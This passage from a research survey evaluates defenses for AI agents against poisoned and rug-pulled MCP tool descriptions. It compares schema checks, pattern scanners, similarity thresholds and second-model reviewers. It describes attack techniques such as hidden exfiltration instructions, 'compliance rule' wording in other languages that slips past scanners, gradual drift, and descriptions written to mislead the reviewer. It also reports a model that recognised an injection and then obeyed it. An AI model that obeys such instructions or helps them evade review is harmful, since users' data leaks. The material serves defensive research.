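The researchers demonstrated the rule on attacks using a scripted agent, a program that always obeys the attacker. In one scenario, a tool that could send reports only to a team's address began to accept any address, and a message in the agent's inbox told the agent to forward reports outside the company. The attack succeeded under the compatibility check, but SchemaCaps suspended the tool and blocked the call. This shows that the client can stop the call, but not how often a real model would attempt it or how well the model would work with some of its tools suspended.

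The rule also depends on a program that compares schemas correctly, which is difficult. In a test with 600 artificial changes, an earlier version of SchemaCaps silently accepted 27 of the 330 that were amplifying. For example, it did not account for the fact that removing an argument with a default can change what the server does. The corrected version silently accepted none of the amplifying changes, but it asked about 123 of the 270 that were not amplifying. The agent's calls have to wait for each decision, which usually takes about 22 milliseconds but took more than ten seconds in the slowest case.

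The sample included no hosted servers, and the rule can't detect new behavior behind an old schema. Its largest gap for rug pulls is step 4, which skips changes to a tool's description or title. Of the 2,004 re-approvals that pinning whole definitions required, 807 were for changes to only that text. Most of the attacks demonstrated so far, including the WhatsApp attack, changed the same text, so a client that used SchemaCaps alone would miss them.

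### Judging a new description by its wording

A tool's description is free text, so software has no set of permitted values to compare. Changing "any city" to "any town" in the description of `weather_current` is harmless. Adding an instruction to include relevant user context for accuracy may lead the agent to send personal information to the weather server, though it also sounds harmless.

The simplest automated check looks for suspicious patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that flags instructions mentioning other tools or web addresses, encoded text, and descriptions of more than 500 characters. They tried it on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 descriptions from ten public servers:

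| Check | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| All three together | 20 of 45 (44%) | 9 of 125 (7%) |

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that referred the model to another tool on the same server, which is common in both good descriptions and malicious ones. The scanner missed 25 scenarios, including some with instructions phrased as company policy or written in another language. These attacks were no weaker than the others. One technique that switched to Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance rule succeeded in 66% of runs against the models.

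Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026) reports better results for the company's own scanner, which caught all 20 malicious tools the company had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. But Workloft, a small company, wrote the test attacks itself, and with only 42 real tools, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 7%. The paper also notes that some real tools include instructions to use them "proactively", or to treat input as data and never as instructions. The second is a safety measure, but it contains the same words as an attack.

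Pattern matching has similar trouble with code. Kraishan checked 294 of a scanner's findings by hand and found that 56% were correct. For unpinned dependencies, a problem visible in the text itself, 93% were correct, but only 17% were correct when the answer depended on how the program later used a value, as with command injection.

### Small edits and large ones

Another approach is to measure how much a tool has changed and ask the user only about large edits. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on tools' code in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, using a fingerprint designed to be similar for similar files. They compared 40 legitimate updates with three malicious ones.

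No threshold separated the malicious updates from the legitimate ones. A threshold strict enough to block all three malicious updates also rejected 22 of the 40 legitimate ones, including every update that added a feature. One loose enough to accept all 40 blocked only one malicious update. Tool descriptions are likely to have the same problem, since a short clause can redirect an agent and a long new paragraph may contain only examples.

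Kan and colleagues also had a language model review the code. When the code was readable, the model rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates and none of 100 legitimate ones. After the researchers scrambled the code so that it still ran but was hard to read, the model rejected only 6.7% of the malicious updates. An attacker can't scramble a description to the same degree, because the agent's model has to understand it. This gives some reason to expect a model to review descriptions better than scrambled code.

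### Review by a second model

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) tests such a reviewer on subtle changes to tool descriptions. Its simulated company assistant has six tools, for tasks such as searching documents and sending mail. Each tool has a harmless description and a malicious one that differs by only a few words. In one malicious description, the mail tool automatically includes relevant information about the user and the organization "for verification purposes".

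Three models, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and one the paper calls LLaMA-3.5, chose tools under eight styles of prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step. A second model then received the user's request, the chosen tool and its description, and decided whether the call was safe. Jamshidi and colleagues compared this reviewer with signed descriptions and with fixed filtering rules. These are the results for descriptions that were malicious from the start:

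| Defense | Attacks blocked | False alarms | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 6.5% | 4.83 s |
| Signed descriptions | 47.0% | 8.2% or 10.3% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 12.9% or 19.5% | 5.47 s |
| Second model | 63.6% | 18.8% or 28.2% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% or 21.8% | 6.45 s |

The paper gives two figures for some false-alarm rates. It also reports that the share of tasks completed fell from 93.5% to 81.2% with the second model. But in every row, this share and the lower false-alarm figure add up to exactly 100%, so the completion figures seem to restate the false-alarm rates and give no separate evidence about the agent's work.

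The second model was the most effective single defense, but it let more than a third of the attacks through and added about a second to each response. In a separate test of rug pulls, the three defenses together blocked 74% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 21% of harmless calls. The 74% figure is hard to interpret, because a client that strictly rejected unsigned changes should have blocked every rug pull by an attacker without the signing key.

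The reviewer also didn't receive the approved description, so it couldn't compare the new text with the old. Jamshidi and colleagues found wording they considered risky, such as "automatically verify" or "include relevant context", in about a quarter of 420 public tool descriptions. A reviewer that could see that someone had just added such a phrase to a weather tool's description would have much more information than one that saw only the finished description.

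*Securing the Tool Layer* (2026) reports much better results for a system called ShieldMCP, which checks a message's structure and judges its intent. It reduced the success rate of malicious tool descriptions from 74% to under 9% across five models, and typically added less than 120 milliseconds per call. These figures cover only attacks, so they don't show how many harmless tools the system would block.

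### Why false alarms matter so much

Nearly all changes are harmless, so even a small rate of false alarms produces far more wrong warnings than right ones. Suppose one description change in 1,000 is malicious. With the second model's block rate of 63.6% and the lower of its two false-alarm rates, the chance that a given warning is correct is

0.636 × 1 / (0.636 × 1 + 0.188 × 999) ≈ 0.3%,

or about one in 300, which would add to consent fatigue.

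As a rough estimate, the same rate would produce about 150 questions for the 807 description or title changes that SchemaCaps ignores, instead of one for each change. Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner would produce about 60 but catch fewer of the attacks. Neither rate comes from real description updates, and nobody has yet published a large test of a model that compares old and new descriptions from actual releases.

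Reviews of other software have similar error rates. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of models used as evaluators, describes a project that searched more than 750,000 custom versions of ChatGPT for violations of OpenAI's rules, using a model's scores and human review. About 73% of its detections were correct. That is accurate enough to give human moderators a list to check, but if a client blocked tools with the same accuracy, about one in four of its blocks would be wrong.

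### Changes in small steps

An attacker can divide a dangerous change into steps that each look harmless. Shen and colleagues list this drift as a form of rug pull. The description of `weather_current` might first require a city, then a city and district "for accuracy", then a street address, and finally the user's home address and travel dates. Each change looks like a minor improvement to a reviewer that compares each version only with the previous one.

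A server can easily exploit a similarity threshold if the client compares each new version of a tool's description only with the previous one. If the client accepts any edit smaller than *t*, then after *n* updates the description can be almost *n* × *t* away from the text the user approved. Comparing every new version with the approved text keeps the total difference below *t*, however many updates the server makes.

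SchemaCaps doesn't accumulate errors in this way, because its test is exact. If the second schema allows nothing beyond the first, and the third nothing beyond the second, then the third allows nothing beyond the first. Ameur and colleagues verified this argument with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Even after suspending a tool, the client must compare each new update with the version the user approved. In one SchemaCaps scenario, an update first lets a tool accept undeclared arguments, and the next update declares a specific one. The second update adds nothing to the version just before it, which already accepted any argument, but it adds a new way to send data out compared with the schema the user approved. SchemaCaps suspends the tool at the first update and keeps it suspended after the second.

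Monitoring systems in other fields keep a long history for the same reason. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that compares each new result with the past seven days to catch sudden failures, and those seven days with the past 30 to catch declines too slow for the first comparison to reveal. But the 30-day average also moves, so a slow enough decline would eventually become the new baseline. Comparing a tool with its approved definition avoids this problem because that definition stays fixed until someone approves another.

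Each re-approval updates that reference, so an attacker could also get the weather tool's changes approved one prompt at a time. A client could make this harder by showing how the new version differs from both the first and the most recent versions the user approved.

The monitor in *MCPShield* limits false alarms by telling its reviewing model to give high scores only if a server's behavior conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. A server that rewrites the description to match its behavior would not meet the first condition.

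### Text that steers the reviewer

An attacker can write a tool description to mislead the model reviewing it as well as the agent, since both read it. The attacker might present a request for personal data as a legal requirement, or claim that a security team has already checked the tool. Recognizing an attack doesn't guarantee the right response, since Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified a malicious description as an injection and then obeyed it.

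Using a different model as the reviewer helps only partly. Jamshidi and colleagues optimized malicious descriptions against one model, and the descriptions kept 61–77% of their effect on the other two. In their own design, the reviewer was generally the same kind of model as the one choosing the tools, and they acknowledge that it may have blind spots. They also had a program search for wordings of the user's request that defeated the defenses, and the share of attacks blocked fell from 60% to 45% for GPT-5.3. Someone who controls only a tool server can't change the user's request, so this test doesn't measure how well an attacker could do by optimizing the description.

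*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) avoids the problem with Tool-Guard, a system that runs two checks without including the suspect descriptions in the context of either. When the researchers reworded their attacks to get past the checks, none succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Tool-Guard can protect the agent's work, but it can't replace a review of the new description, which requires reading the text.

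A client can limit the damage by letting the reviewing model add warnings to approval requests but not cancel them. If an attacker misleads the model, the user is still asked to approve the change. However, this doesn't reduce the number of requests. To do that, the client has to let the model approve some changes by itself, and an attacker can then get a malicious description approved by misleading only the model.
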